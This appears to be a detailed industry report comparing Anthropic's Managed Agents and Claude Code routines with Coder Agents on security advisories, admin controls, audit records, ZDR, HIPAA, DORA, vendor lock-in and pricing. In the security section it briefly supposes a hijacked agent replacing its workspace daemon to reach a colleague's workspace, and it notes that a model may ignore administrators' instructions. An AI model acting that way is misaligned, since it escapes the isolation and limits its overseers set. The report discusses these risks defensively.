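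Anthropic says the intrusion did not reach customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it shut off access the same day and has no evidence that anybody else exploited the flaws. Anthropic also says Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was. The intrusion shows that attackers can get into Anthropic's business systems, but it is not evidence that they can get into the systems that run customers' agents.

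Coder's control plane concentrates risk within one company. It holds the model keys and the chats, and it can run commands in every workspace. Coder publishes security advisories for its software, and each customer has to install the fixes. Recent ones include:

- **September 2025.** A flaw in session handling could let an attacker compromise prebuilt workspaces through a system identity they shared. OSV's *GHSA-j6xf-jwrj-v5qp* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it 8.1 out of 10 for severity.
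- **December 2025.** Coder's software had written sensitive workspace settings to logs in plain text, according to OSV's *GHSA-jf75-p25m-pw74* (2025). The rating was 7.8.
- **May 2026.** OSV's *GHSA-686c-7vgv-v3fx* (2026) lists a moderate flaw of a type that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic's security team was one of two parties that found it independently.
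- **Mid-2026.** A workspace could claim network routes that belonged to another workspace. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55428* credits Anthropic's security team with this discovery too, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55428* lists affected versions in several release series, including 2.33 and 2.34. The same updates fixed a flaw that let a template's author intercept another user's editor and terminal sessions, as OffSeq's *GHSA-9rjw-3gwp-f59v* explains.
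- **July 2026.** A tampered workspace daemon could redirect the control plane's requests to someone else's workspace, according to GitLab (2026). OffSeq's *GHSA-qrwj-vh9x-gw5v* warns that an attacker could read and change files there, and possibly run commands.

The July flaw is the most relevant to hijacked agents because it broke the separation between users that Coder promises. An agent with enough control of its own workspace to replace the daemon might have been able to reach a colleague's workspace. There was no workaround, so customers had to upgrade. The Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists 2.34.4 as the first safe version in the 2.34 series. Version 2.34.2 had fixed the earlier route flaw, so a company that had promptly installed that update had to upgrade again.

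The number of advisories does not show that Coder's software is weaker than Anthropic's, because anyone can inspect Coder's code and Coder has to tell customers about a flaw so that they can fix it. Anthropic can repair its hosted service for every customer at once. A company that takes weeks to install security updates may well be safer with the hosted service, even though a serious breach there could affect far more organisations.

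Partial self-hosting still depends on Anthropic. An attacker who took control of Anthropic's session queue or agent loop could presumably send commands into many customers' networks, where only each sandbox's limits would restrict what those commands could do. The fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents avoids this route of attack, but its owner must patch the server, as with Coder.

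## Who sets the rules, sees the record and answers to regulators?

Coder Agents gives a company's administrators the most control over how its developers use agents. The developer who creates a Claude Code routine makes most of the choices for it, and whoever writes the application makes them for Managed Agents. Anthropic keeps the record of what an agent did in both products, except in the fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents. Coder's customers keep their own records. Hospitals and banks also have legal duties, and running the sandbox themselves removes few of those duties.

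### Who decides what an agent may do

| Setting | Coder Agents | Claude Code routine | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers choose from a list that administrators approve | The routine's owner | The application's developers |
| Standing instructions | Administrators | The routine's owner | The application's developers |
| Outside tools | Administrators, who can make an MCP server optional or mandatory | The routine's owner, from their own connectors | The application's developers |
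| Network access | Administrators, through templates | The routine's owner, through the cloud environment | The application's developers, or the company's firewall if it hosts the sandbox |
| Spending | Monthly budget for each user | Subscription allowance, plus extra usage if the organisation pays for it | Budget for each run |

Coder enforces its settings in the control plane, so developers cannot override them, according to *Platform controls*. Changes to the company's standing instructions apply only to new chats. If an administrator adds a rule against editing the payments code, chats already open keep the old instructions, but any sub-agents they start get the new ones.

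The agent also reads instruction files in the workspace, which a developer can usually edit, so Coder goes too far when it claims that developers have no local configuration to modify. Coder acknowledges that a model may ignore an instruction and says it intends to enforce important limits, such as where an agent may push code, through infrastructure instead. Administrators still depend on the Git server's rules and the token's permissions to restrict pushes.

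By default, a Coder agent can take up to 1,200 steps in one turn, and each step is a model response. That limit is too high to keep costs down, so the monthly budgets matter more. If a user belongs to several groups with budgets, the largest one applies, so adding someone to a group with a larger budget raises their limit. An automated job presumably counts against the budget of the user whose token it uses, so a busy nightly job could leave that user without an agent during the day.

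Anthropic's main control over routines is a single switch that lets an Owner, an administrative role on Team and Enterprise plans, turn them off for every member. Anthropic says this also stops existing routines. An Owner can't use the switch to allow a harmless nightly clean-up while blocking a routine that can write to the company's issue tracker. Each routine belongs to an individual account, so a platform team can't publish one approved routine for everybody.

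Companies can set finer rules through managed settings, which control what Claude Code may do. Administrators can deliver these from Anthropic's servers or put them in a file on the runner's machine. Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* explains that a session checks the server first and, if it finds any settings there, ignores everything in the file except environment variables. An administrator who adds one minor rule on claude.ai could therefore disable stricter ones in the file.

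Anthropic warns that neither the server-managed settings nor the organisation's claude.ai policies reach sessions on runners that send model requests to Bedrock or Google Cloud. The organisation has to put its rules in the runner's own file, and it should attempt a forbidden action to check that they work. The team that operates the runners can also use the start-up script to replace the permission mode that Anthropic sends, and another managed file to limit sessions to an approved list of MCP servers.

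Anthropic keeps some influence even over the fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents. If a safety check refuses a request to Anthropic's API, another Claude model may answer it. Vonk found that Anthropic chooses the substitute, which may be less capable, and that customers learn of the switch only by reading the session afterwards. A company that has approved only one model should turn this feature off. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The New Stack that self-hosting customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A company that accepts this condition needs someone on call at night and at weekends.

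### What remains after a run

Suppose an agent's fix to the login service exposes customer data, and nobody notices for two months. An investigator would want the prompt, the tool calls and their results.

| Arrangement | Who holds the record | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted or with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes the session |
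| Routines, including those in a self-hosted environment | Anthropic | No company retention period applies, but the owner can delete a run |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Customer | Until the customer deletes the session |
| Coder Agents | Customer | 30 days for archived chats |

If the developer archived the chat after the repair, Coder's default retention period would have led to its deletion before anybody noticed the leak, which could ruin this investigation. Administrators can set a longer period, and they can also back up the chats because they are in the company's own database. Coder advertises a central view of prompts, tool calls, models and spending, which makes the record convenient to use while it exists.

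Anthropic's transcripts can last longer, but customers have less control over them. Enterprise customers can set a retention period for ordinary chats. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, this period does not apply to Managed Agents or to features that run Claude Code in the cloud, except for cloud sessions that Claude starts from a chat. A company that has promised to erase all transcripts after 90 days would have to delete its Managed Agents sessions itself.

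Evidence from a routine could also disappear too early. A routine's owner can delete any run from a menu, so the person whose routine caused the leak could remove the transcript. Anthropic keeps an Activity Feed for six years as part of its compliance tools, according to its *API and data retention*. But Anthropic mentions transcripts of remote sessions only for two other products, Cowork (an agent for office work) and Claude Tag (which takes tasks in Slack). A company that uses routines should find out what it could still retrieve after an employee deletes a run.

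Managed Agents can send its log of tool calls and results to a company's monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Pogorelec points out that security teams can then examine agents' activity alongside the other activity they monitor. The exported copy survives if somebody deletes the session, but it may contain source code, which would give the company another store of sensitive data to protect.

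Customers who host all of Managed Agents must write their own policy for deleting sessions, since the server never deletes them based on age. Without one, the database will gradually accumulate the contents of every file the agents have read.

### Whose action was it?

Agents from both companies often act under a developer's name, which can make the Git history misleading. If Alice's routine pushes a faulty fix overnight, GitHub shows her as the author, just as it would if she had written the code herself or an intruder had used her account. An investigator needs the agent's transcript to tell these cases apart. Colleagues may also trust the change too much because they assume Alice has checked it.

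A shared bot account shows that an agent did the work but not who assigned it. It can also weaken code review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but an engineer may be able to approve one that a bot opened at their request.

Recording the agent and the person separately is better, and self-hosted environments for Claude Code have good tools for this. Each session has a signed token that identifies the session's creator. The company's services can verify the token and issue short-lived credentials for that person. The runner also supplies the creator's email address if Anthropic has recorded it. A script can add the address and the session's ID to each commit as trailers, labelled lines at the end of the commit message. A reviewer would then know that an agent made the change and where to find the transcript. Anthropic considers the address suitable as a label, but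 tells companies to verify the token before they use it to grant access.

Some sessions have no human creator. When somebody gives Claude a task in a Slack channel through Claude Tag, the session belongs to the Claude Tag agent, so the company would have to search Slack to find out who assigned the task.

Coder connects every agent action to an identity from the company's single sign-on system. For an automated job, that identity is only the token's owner, so the script should label the chat with the build number or the name of the colleague responsible.

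With Managed Agents, the customer's application can identify the user who asked for the work, so its developers should store that user's name with the session ID. Giving each user a separate vault also makes actions in Slack traceable to that user.

### Zero Data Retention and patient information

Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not store prompts or replies after answering a request. Most of its agents cannot run this way because they need a stored transcript. American healthcare organisations have a similar difficulty with HIPAA, the law that protects patient information. They need a business associate agreement with any company that handles it for them. A coding agent can easily come across patient information, for example in a crash report that includes a patient's name.

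| Arrangement | ZDR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted or with a self-hosted sandbox | Not covered | Not covered |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Covers requests to Claude | Not covered |
| Claude Code routines | Almost certainly unavailable | Unavailable with the HIPAA configuration |
| Claude Code in a self-hosted environment | Unavailable | Unavailable with the HIPAA configuration |
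| Coder Agents with Claude through Anthropic's API | Can cover ordinary model requests | Can cover ordinary model requests |

A feature that ZDR does not cover is riskier than one that is unavailable, because developers may still be able to use it. Anthropic tells customers with its older form of ZDR not to rely on the API to block features outside the arrangement. A developer at one of these companies could start a Managed Agents session without any warning, and Anthropic would store the transcript. For organisations with HIPAA enabled, the API rejects the request.

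Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for Enterprise plans covers Claude Code on a developer's own machine. Once a company applies it, Anthropic makes cloud sessions unavailable, including routines. Anthropic is less explicit about routines under zero data retention (ZDR). According to its *Zero data retention*, Anthropic disables Claude Code features that have to store prompts or replies, and routines depend on stored transcripts. Anthropic also excludes ZDR customers from self-hosted environments, which run the same kind of session as routines. Many of the organisations with the strictest data rules therefore cannot use self-hosted environments to keep Claude Code's work on their own machines.

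Zero data retention covers only work done through the company's own Anthropic organisation. If a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, Anthropic may store the session, so administrators should use managed settings to require the company login.

The fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents avoids the transcript problem because the customer stores the transcripts. An existing ZDR arrangement then covers its requests like any other request to Claude. The same is true of Coder Agents, but administrators should check its web search because Anthropic's newer search tools run code on Anthropic's servers by default, which puts them outside ZDR and HIPAA coverage.

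The choice of model can cancel these benefits. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, wherever customers buy them. A company could run Coder Agents and keep every chat in its own database, and its prompts to Fable would still be stored elsewhere. With Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider holds the retained data instead of Anthropic.

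Anthropic has begun to offer an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which puts misuse-monitoring data in storage the customer owns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for it and is introducing it in phases. Eligible companies can use Fable and Mythos this way without Anthropic storing their prompts, but the hosted Managed Agents service will not run sessions for them. Under ordinary ZDR and HIPAA arrangements, if Anthropic's safety systems flag content, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

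### What DORA requires of a bank

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how banks and other financial firms contract for information technology services. A bank must keep a register of its providers that lists each service, how important it is and where its data is held. The contracts must cover where a provider processes and stores data, audits by the bank and its regulator, subcontracting, and the return or deletion of data when the contract ends. The bank also needs a tested exit plan for critical functions.

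Coder cites DORA as one reason a company might want to host the whole agent. When Coder announced Agent Relay, The Next Web argued that moving only the tool calls in-house doesn't change a bank's duties, because they depend on the provider and the contract, not on where code runs. Cursor still runs the agent loop and inference, so it remains a third-party provider. Cursor also depends on other companies for models, and OpenAI stopped supplying it after SpaceX bought Cursor. The Next Web argues that a DORA contract should document this kind of dependency.

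The argument is a journalist's reading of the law. It seems sound, but a bank would need its own legal advice. Location still matters, because the contract has to state where the data is. A bank that keeps its repository and passwords on its own machines also entrusts less to Cursor and has less to negotiate.

By the same reasoning, a bank that uses Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox still has Anthropic as a provider, and the contract must also cover the stored transcripts and memory. Anthropic is also a provider when the bank runs Claude Code in a self-hosted environment, because Anthropic keeps the queue and the transcripts. If the model requests go to Bedrock, the bank must assess two providers for one agent.

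If the bank hosts all of Managed Agents and uses Bedrock, Amazon is the provider that processes its data. Many banks probably already have Amazon in their registers, but they might still have to account for Anthropic as the software supplier and model developer.

A bank that uses Coder Agents with an outside model has much the same obligations. It has to register the model provider, agree suitable terms with it and, for a critical function, plan an exit. It may also have to register Coder as the supplier of the software and support, even though Coder does not receive the bank's code. If the bank runs its own model, it has no outside inference provider to register.

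The amount of work also depends on what the agent does. A bank could reasonably rate an agent's documentation updates as unimportant, because little would happen if the service stopped. But if engineers rely on an agent to repair the payment system at night, the bank may have to treat that work as critical and show that it can manage without the provider.

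## How hard is it to change the model, the agent or the host?

A company that uses Coder Agents can pick another provider's model from a menu, whereas a customer of Managed Agents or routines can only switch to another Claude model. Changing the agent or the host takes real work with all three products. Prompts and skills are ordinary text and easy to move, but a customer who leaves usually has to set up triggers, credentials and machine definitions again.

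Engineers call the difficulty of switching lock-in. It has several parts, and a company can remove one while the others remain. A team that moves Claude Code from Anthropic's servers to its own has changed the host but still depends on Anthropic for the model and the agent loop.

### What a departing customer keeps, rewrites or loses

| What the work depends on | Managed Agents | Claude Code routines | Coder Agents |
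|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Has to leave the service to use anything but Claude | Has to leave routines to use anything but Claude | Keeps the agent and selects another model |
| Agent loop | Loses Anthropic's loop, rewrites the application that calls it | Can keep Claude Code and run it elsewhere | Loses Coder's loop, rewrites scripts that call its API |
| Stored state | Keeps exported memory and copied logs, loses access to vault secrets | Keeps pushed code, leaves transcripts with Anthropic | Keeps all chats in its own database |
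| Configuration | Keeps prompts, rewrites agent, environment and schedule definitions | Keeps prompts, rewrites triggers and connectors | Keeps prompts and skills, rewrites most of each template |
| Infrastructure platform | Has little to dismantle if Anthropic hosts everything | Has little to dismantle | May have to move human developers' workspaces too |

The model setting in Managed Agents takes the name of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Sessions*. A customer who hosts the whole service can buy Claude from a different cloud company, but that does not add other companies' models. A Coder customer can switch providers but still has to retest its prompts, because the same request might lead one model to make a small repair and another to rewrite half the file.

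Customers who want to stop running agents on Anthropic's servers but keep using Claude can use the Agent SDK, a software library that contains the machinery of Claude Code. The customer's own program runs the agent loop. Anthropic says the library can store session state locally or on external storage and export activity records to the customer's monitoring system. The customer has to supply the servers, the sandboxes and a way to run many agents at once, all of which Managed Agents is meant to provide.

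Developers can read a session's events through the API, but the events have Anthropic's own types, such as one that approves or denies a tool call. Another agent could therefore read the session log as background but could not resume the session from it. Most companies probably need old logs only as records, so they can copy the logs and let unfinished sessions end before moving.

An agent's memory is easier to move. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, and *Using agent memory* says they can do this through the API or a web console. A company could put these files in a repository and tell its next agent to read them. That agent could still use notes about how the login service works, but not those about the quirks of Anthropic's sandbox.

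Vaults are harder to move, because the API never returns the secrets in them. If the company has its own copy of an ordinary API key, it can enter the key again elsewhere. That may not work for an access token to Alice's Slack account, because Anthropic can renew the token when it expires, and the company's copy may no longer be valid. Alice would then have to authorise the new agent herself, and a company with 2,000 users would have to ask each of them to do the same. OpenAI also withholds the secrets in its agent vaults, so this is an ordinary security precaution rather than a way to lock in Anthropic's customers.

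According to Coder, its customers already have their chats and can list them through the API, filtering by details such as the state of a pull request. The records are in Coder's format, so another product would need a conversion program to display them.

MCP servers and repository skills aren't tied to a single product. A Coder workspace can supply skills from an `.agents/skills/` folder and a list of MCP servers from a `.mcp.json` file, and both can stay in the repository when the company changes agents. The company still has to set up the credentials for those servers again. Coder's templates use Terraform, a widely used language for describing infrastructure (Coder, 2026). An engineer could reuse a template's description of a machine but would have to replace the parts that connect it to Coder.

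A company can also keep its triggers outside both vendors' products. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, describes a GitHub tool that lets developers write each task as a Markdown file, which it turns into a standard GitHub Actions workflow that runs a coding agent. The prompt and the trigger are then in the repository, where colleagues can review changes to them. The company depends on GitHub instead, but many companies already do.

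Leaving Coder altogether would be the largest change, since a big customer may have hundreds of engineers working on the platform. But a company can drop Coder's agent and keep the workspaces, for example by running Claude Code in them.

### Moving twenty unattended tasks

Suppose a company has twenty routines. Twelve run on a schedule, five review pull requests, and a monitoring tool starts the other three through the API. Eight use connectors to Slack or Linear. To move them to Coder Agents, the company would do the following:

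1. Copy the twenty prompts into files in its repositories. Most of the text can stay the same, but each prompt has to name its repository and any tools whose names have changed.
2. Write a Coder template with the packages that the routines' setup scripts used to install, and add network rules. One template might serve all twenty tasks if the repositories use similar tools.
3. Put the twelve schedules into its own scheduler, start the five reviews from GitHub Actions, and change the address, token and format of the monitoring tool's three requests.
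4. Connect Slack and Linear again as MCP servers, because the old connectors belong to the routine owners' claude.ai accounts.
5. Run each task on a test copy of its repository and compare the result with the routine's.

The company loses little history that the tasks need, because every routine run starts with a fresh copy of the code. It should save any transcripts it wants before closing the old accounts.

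The company might need to stagger its scheduled tasks. If all twelve are scheduled for 2 a.m. and take 20 minutes each, they would run in three batches under a licence that allows five agents at once, and the last would finish at about 3 a.m. The company should also keep using the same Claude model at first, so that if a task gets worse, the engineers know the cause is the loop, the prompt or the machine. They can try other models later.

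In the other direction, the twelve schedules become settings in routines, and the company no longer has to operate a scheduler. Routines allow only one scheduled run an hour, but the company's old scheduler could start a task every 15 minutes through the API. Each prompt moves from the request into a saved routine, which somebody has to own. If the company divides the twenty routines evenly among four engineers, five could stop when one engineer leaves.

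Tasks that used GPT or a self-hosted model need new tests with Claude. Scripts that send a second message to an existing Coder chat, such as the one that reports a repeated build failure, need a different design because each API call to a routine starts a new session. The tasks also lose access to internal services unless the company uses a self-hosted environment. Coder workspaces can serve as the runners there, so the company could keep its templates even if it stops using Coder's agent.

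Managed Agents would avoid the problem of personal ownership and could run the 15-minute task on its own schedule, but the company would have to write an application to receive the GitHub events and the alerts. If the company later left, it would have to rewrite that application and would need a scheduler again, since Anthropic presents scheduled deployments as a way to avoid building one. On Coder, any rubrics written for the outcomes feature would have to move into a prompt or a separate check, because Coder's list of built-in tools includes no grading agent.

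Whichever way a company moves, the prompts will probably take the least time and the credentials and testing the most. A company can prepare for a later move by keeping prompts in its repositories, storing its own copy of each API key in a secrets manager, and starting runs from its own CI system even where the vendor offers a trigger.

### Is a loop built for one model better?

Coder argues that most agent tools tie their users to one provider, and that this dependence deepens as a company builds more workflows on the tool. Its answer is to separate how agents run from which models they use, so that a company can adopt a better model without changing its machines, permissions or scripts. InfoQ reported that Coder's chief executive, Rob Whiteley, considers running agents safely, with the right tools, context and restrictions, harder than building them.

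On the other side, the blog post *Coder Agents vs Codex CLI* (2026) questions whether Coder's agent can match one whose maker trained the model alongside it. OpenAI trained its Codex models to write edits in a particular format, and its own agent applies those edits to the files. Coder's editing tool instead replaces one piece of text with another, so a Codex model has to use a format it was trained on less. Good models can probably adapt, but more of their edits may fail along the way.

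According to the same post, Codex also works with other companies' models, through Amazon Bedrock or a server on the user's own machine. A company that wants only a choice of models therefore doesn't need Coder, though OpenAI designed many of Codex's features around its own models.

Anthropic describes Managed Agents as "purpose-built for Claude". In its internal tests on generating structured files, the service raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The tests did not cover bug fixes, and a standard prompting loop is a weaker baseline than a finished product such as Codex or Coder Agents. The result supports buying a good loop over writing a basic one, but it is little evidence of whether Claude works better in Anthropic's loop than in Coder's.

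Outside tests have found larger differences. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor reported one in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the researchers' own older loop and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors by hand raised the second score to 95%. Kapoor suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the model to Claude Code. He also considered whether the older loop's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, held back a stronger one.

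But a model sometimes scores higher in another company's agent than in its maker's own. In early 2026, the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 58% in Claude Code. The same model scored about 70% in Droid, an agent from Factory, which does not make its own frontier model.

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026) describes how LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, raised its agent's score on the same benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% by tuning only the loop and keeping OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex as the model. One change made the agent check its work before it stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the loop, and LangChain attributed the gap to not having repeated the tuning for Claude.

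These results favour a loop tuned to the model, whether the model's maker or someone else does the tuning. Coder would have to repeat that work for every important model, whereas Anthropic only has to tune for Claude. Customers of Managed Agents get Anthropic's changes to the loop automatically, although a change that helps most customers could disrupt a task that worked well before.

None of these tests includes Coder's loop, and all of them use models that have since been replaced. A company can get better evidence by giving both agents 50 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, with the same Claude model and the original tests, and counting the correct repairs. If Coder's agent fixes 38 and Anthropic's fixes 40, the freedom to change models is probably worth the difference. If Coder's agent fixes only 25, that would be a strong reason to keep Anthropic's loop.

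### Coder's own lock-in

Coder's design reduces dependence on a model provider but increases dependence on Coder. Coder itself argues that the lasting decision is the choice of infrastructure underneath the agents, which is what it sells. Customers build up templates, user permissions, budgets and scripts on that infrastructure, and they would have to rebuild much of this set-up to move to a rival platform. InfoQ names TrueFoundry and Fiddler as other control planes that work with many models.

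Even customers who stay with Coder have had to make some changes. Besides the new API addresses and the end of Coder Tasks, version 2.37 did not carry over administrators' and users' overrides of the default models, so they had to set them again. Companies that had used a start-up option to hide Coder Tasks had to remove it before upgrading, because Coder warned that the server would not start otherwise.

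Coder's open-source licence limits the damage if a customer's relationship with Coder ends. Coder released its software in 2022 under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) (Martinez, 2025, *Coder Community*), which lets anyone run, inspect and change it. A company that changes the software must offer the new source code to people who use that version over a network. Coder could choose another licence for future versions, but it could not withdraw the rights it granted with earlier ones.

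The free Community edition includes Coder Agents, so a company that stopped paying could still run the agent. But a separate commercial agreement covers the paid features, and Coder (2022) published an early version of it. According to Coder's *Pricing*, Community lacks audit logs, template permissions, prebuilt workspaces and the high-availability option, which helps the service survive the loss of a server. A bank that depends on those features could not simply switch to the free edition.

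A company that gave up AI Premium, the top plan, would also return to the limit of five agents at once. According to Coder's *Licensing & Usage*, AI Premium customers can run any number of agents at once within the working time they have bought. The plan also requires the installation to send Coder its total agent time for each hour. These reports contain no chats or user names, and customers with air-gapped systems can ask Coder for another reporting method.

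It is unclear how well the free Community edition would work with every current feature. Coder says its agents automatically send model requests through AI Gateway, but its price list excludes AI Gateway from Community. The exclusion may cover only the budgets and records that AI Gateway adds, but a company that plans to use Community in an emergency should install and test it.

A customer of Anthropic's hosted service would have fewer options if Anthropic closed Managed Agents or changed its terms, because the customer could not keep running the old service from its source code.

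### When Anthropic's models became unavailable

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and argues that a supposedly voluntary system of government review had become a licensing system in practice.

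For 19 days, a company whose agents used either model had to find a substitute. Switching to a less capable Claude model was simplest and required changing one setting in Managed Agents or a routine. Tasks that needed the strongest model might have failed more often, but the company could keep its triggers, credentials and machines unchanged.

A Coder customer had the same option and could also switch to another provider. Self-hosting the agent loop would not have kept the withdrawn models available, because the models run elsewhere. Buying Claude through a cloud company would probably not have helped either, since the order applied to the models and not to Anthropic's servers.

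A second provider would have helped only a company that already had a contract, a working connection and prompts tested with that provider's model. An administrator who began this work on 12 June might have finished shortly before Claude returned. A bank could include this testing in the exit plan that DORA requires for critical functions.

American providers can also face restrictions at the same time. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company with contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI could still have used OpenAI's older models, but it could not rely on having one provider's newest model when the government restricted the other's.

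The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a different kind of test because it has lasted much longer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

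*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

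A defence contractor may therefore have to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon. Moving the sandbox or even the whole agent into its own network would not help, because Anthropic would still be the company that made the model. If the contractor relies on Managed Agents for that work, it has to replace both the agent and the model. With Coder Agents, it could put the defence project in a separate organisation within its installation, enable only other companies' models there, and continue to use Claude for its other projects.

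Here a second provider solves most of the technical problem, but the contractor would still need legal advice on what the designation covers. The contractor might also have to show that nobody used Claude for the project, but Coder's records would not include developers' use of Claude Code on their own laptops.

### How good are the models a company can run itself?

An open-weight model is the surest protection against a provider cutting off access, because a company can download it and run it on its own hardware, where no supplier can switch it off. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading hosted models.

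The research institute Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025. Its index, which combines many benchmarks, helps show what a delay means. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year when Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 and beat the previous record by five points, 174 to 169. At the usual pace, that is about four months of progress.

Many companies could accept a gap of that size for routine work. If a hosted model could reliably repair crashes in the login service last spring, an open-weight model of similar ability can probably do so now. The gap matters more for long, unsupervised tasks, where one wrong decision early on can waste hours of work.

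In practice the gap may be wider than it is between the best models. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a company might have to run a smaller one. Some banks and government agencies may also refuse to use a Chinese model, even on an isolated network, which would leave them with weaker choices. Few open-weight models will have been tuned much for Coder's loop, so a company should test the model and the agent together before relying on them in place of Claude.

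## What does each cost, and who keeps it running?

The model accounts for most of the cost of an unattended coding agent, whoever hosts the rest. Anthropic charges little to run the agent loop and the sandbox, so a company will rarely save money by moving them to its own machines. The move also adds engineering work, and Coder may require a licence whose price it does not publish.

### What Anthropic charges for Managed Agents

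Managed Agents customers pay for running time and for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2026, Anthropic listed these prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Storing input in the cache | Rereading it from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
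| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The cache columns matter most for agents, because Claude rereads the conversation with every request, often dozens of times in one run. At these prices, the cache keeps the text for five minutes. If a test takes ten minutes, you may have to pay to store the conversation again.

Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour while a session is running and nothing while it is idle or recovering from an error. Web searches cost $10 per thousand, and keeping inference in the United States adds 10% to token prices. Anthropic's half-price rate for batches of non-urgent requests does not apply to Managed Agents. Customers who want to host the whole service themselves have to ask Anthropic for a price.

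### How routines use a subscription

Routine runs count against the owner's subscription allowance and have no separate price. On a Team plan, that allowance comes with a seat. A standard seat costs $25 a month and a premium seat costs $125, or $20 and $100 a month with annual billing.

Anthropic gives the allowances on its individual plans only relative to each other. Max, for example, has five times Pro's weekly limit. A company therefore can't predict how many nightly bug fixes a seat will cover. It has to run the routine for a week and check how much of the allowance it used.

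After that, the organisation can pay for more runs with usage credits, at the token prices in the table. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*, Team customers buy credits in advance, while Enterprise customers with seat allowances pay at the end of the month. Owners can cap monthly spending on credits or leave it unlimited. The cap isn't exact, because Anthropic counts a request's tokens only after answering it. Newer Enterprise plans include no allowance, so every routine run costs money.

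Team, Max and Ultra subscribers also get monthly API credits, which have covered Managed Agents since October, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Anthropic pools a Team plan's credits and caps the pool at $500 a month. For example, a team with three standard and two premium seats gets $260. These credits can't pay for extra routine runs, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

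### What Coder charges after the beta

Coder has three plans. Community is free, Premium is priced per user per year, and AI Premium has a negotiated price. Coder doesn't publish prices for either paid plan. Only AI Premium removes the limit of five active agents.

The only public price for Premium is on AWS Marketplace, where *Coder Premium* lists the platform at $50,000 for 12 months, plus "consumption costs" in units of one cent. The listing leaves the definition of a unit to the contract and doesn't specify how many users the $50,000 covers. Amazon's charges for the machines are extra.

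AI Premium customers buy a pool of Agent Time. According to Coder's *Licensing & usage*, this is the time models spend producing the agents' messages, including summaries and sub-agents' work. It excludes the time commands take to run in the workspace, which Anthropic's running time includes. If a 20-minute run spends 15 minutes on tests, Anthropic charges for all 20 minutes and Coder counts about five. But three sub-agents that each use ten minutes of model time take 30 minutes from Coder's pool, even if they work simultaneously.

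Coder warns administrators before the pool runs out. After that, a limit on simultaneous agents applies until the customer buys more time.

### A monthly estimate

The estimate below is for a company that has an agent investigate 100 bugs a day with Claude Opus 5.5. The workload is invented, and the result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent works every day of a 30-day month, which makes 3,000 runs.
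- Each run lasts 20 minutes, and Claude is producing output for 12 of them.
- The loop makes 40 requests per run and rereads an average of 50,000 tokens from the cache each time, or 2 million in all.
- Each run adds 100,000 new tokens to the cache and produces 20,000 tokens of output.
- The cache never expires during a run, and there are no web searches, sub-agents, API credits or discounts.
- Both companies' loops use the same number of tokens, and the Coder customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic.
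- A Coder workspace stays on for an hour per run, including start-up and idle time, and costs $0.05 an hour.

The last price is what Anthropic charges for an hour of a container in its separate code execution tool. It is a stand-in, since Coder customers pay whatever their own machines cost. A large project may need a machine that costs ten times that hourly price.

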